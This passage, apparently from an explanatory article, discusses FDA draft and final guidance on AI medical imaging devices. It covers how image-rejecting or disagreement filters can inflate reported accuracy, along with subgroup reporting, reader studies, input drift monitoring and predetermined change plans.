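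At a minimum, a hospital should measure coverage and retained accuracy separately for each group. This takes many diagnosed scans, because each group would need its own 149 error-free kept scans to support a 2% error limit.

### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, addresses a closely related problem in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The guidance discusses software that discards "low-quality" images before diagnosis. Some of those images may be good but difficult to diagnose. The FDA gives the example of two skin-disease apps with the same diagnostic model, one of which appears to perform better only because it rejects more photographs.

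The guidance recommends that manufacturers report how many cases the software discards and recalculate accuracy with all of those cases counted as wrong. The same check makes sense for a disagreement filter. It lowers accuracy from 91.5% to 50.7% on the Stanford scans and from 93.6% to 75.5% on the bone X-rays. This underestimates accuracy, since about two-thirds of the excluded Stanford answers were right, but it stops a developer from improving the reported accuracy simply by excluding more scans.

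The FDA also recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and imaging equipment. For software that assists doctors, it asks for evidence of how well the doctor and the device perform together, usually from a study in which doctors read the same kind of images with and without the software. Such a study of an ensemble filter would have to cover the scans the filter excludes.

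For unfamiliar inputs, the draft calls for manufacturers to list the compatible scanners and acceptable imaging protocols, and to test the device against foreseeable changes in its inputs. It also describes a plan to monitor for changes in the images, patients and disease prevalence after a device goes on sale. The FDA generally does not require such a plan for devices cleared on the basis of similarity to one already on the market, but it can require one for new types of devices and for devices that need full premarket approval.

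Even the final version of this guidance would not be binding. The FDA has put it on the B-list of guidance it plans to finalise. Fang and colleagues want policymakers to go further and consider making performance monitoring a condition of deployment.

A hospital's filter may also need a new threshold after the device is on sale. Changes to an approved device often need a new submission, but a manufacturer can describe planned changes in advance and have the FDA authorise them together with the device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI in August 2025. In principle, such a plan could specify how the manufacturer will reset the disagreement threshold for each new hospital and how many diagnosed scans from that hospital it must use.
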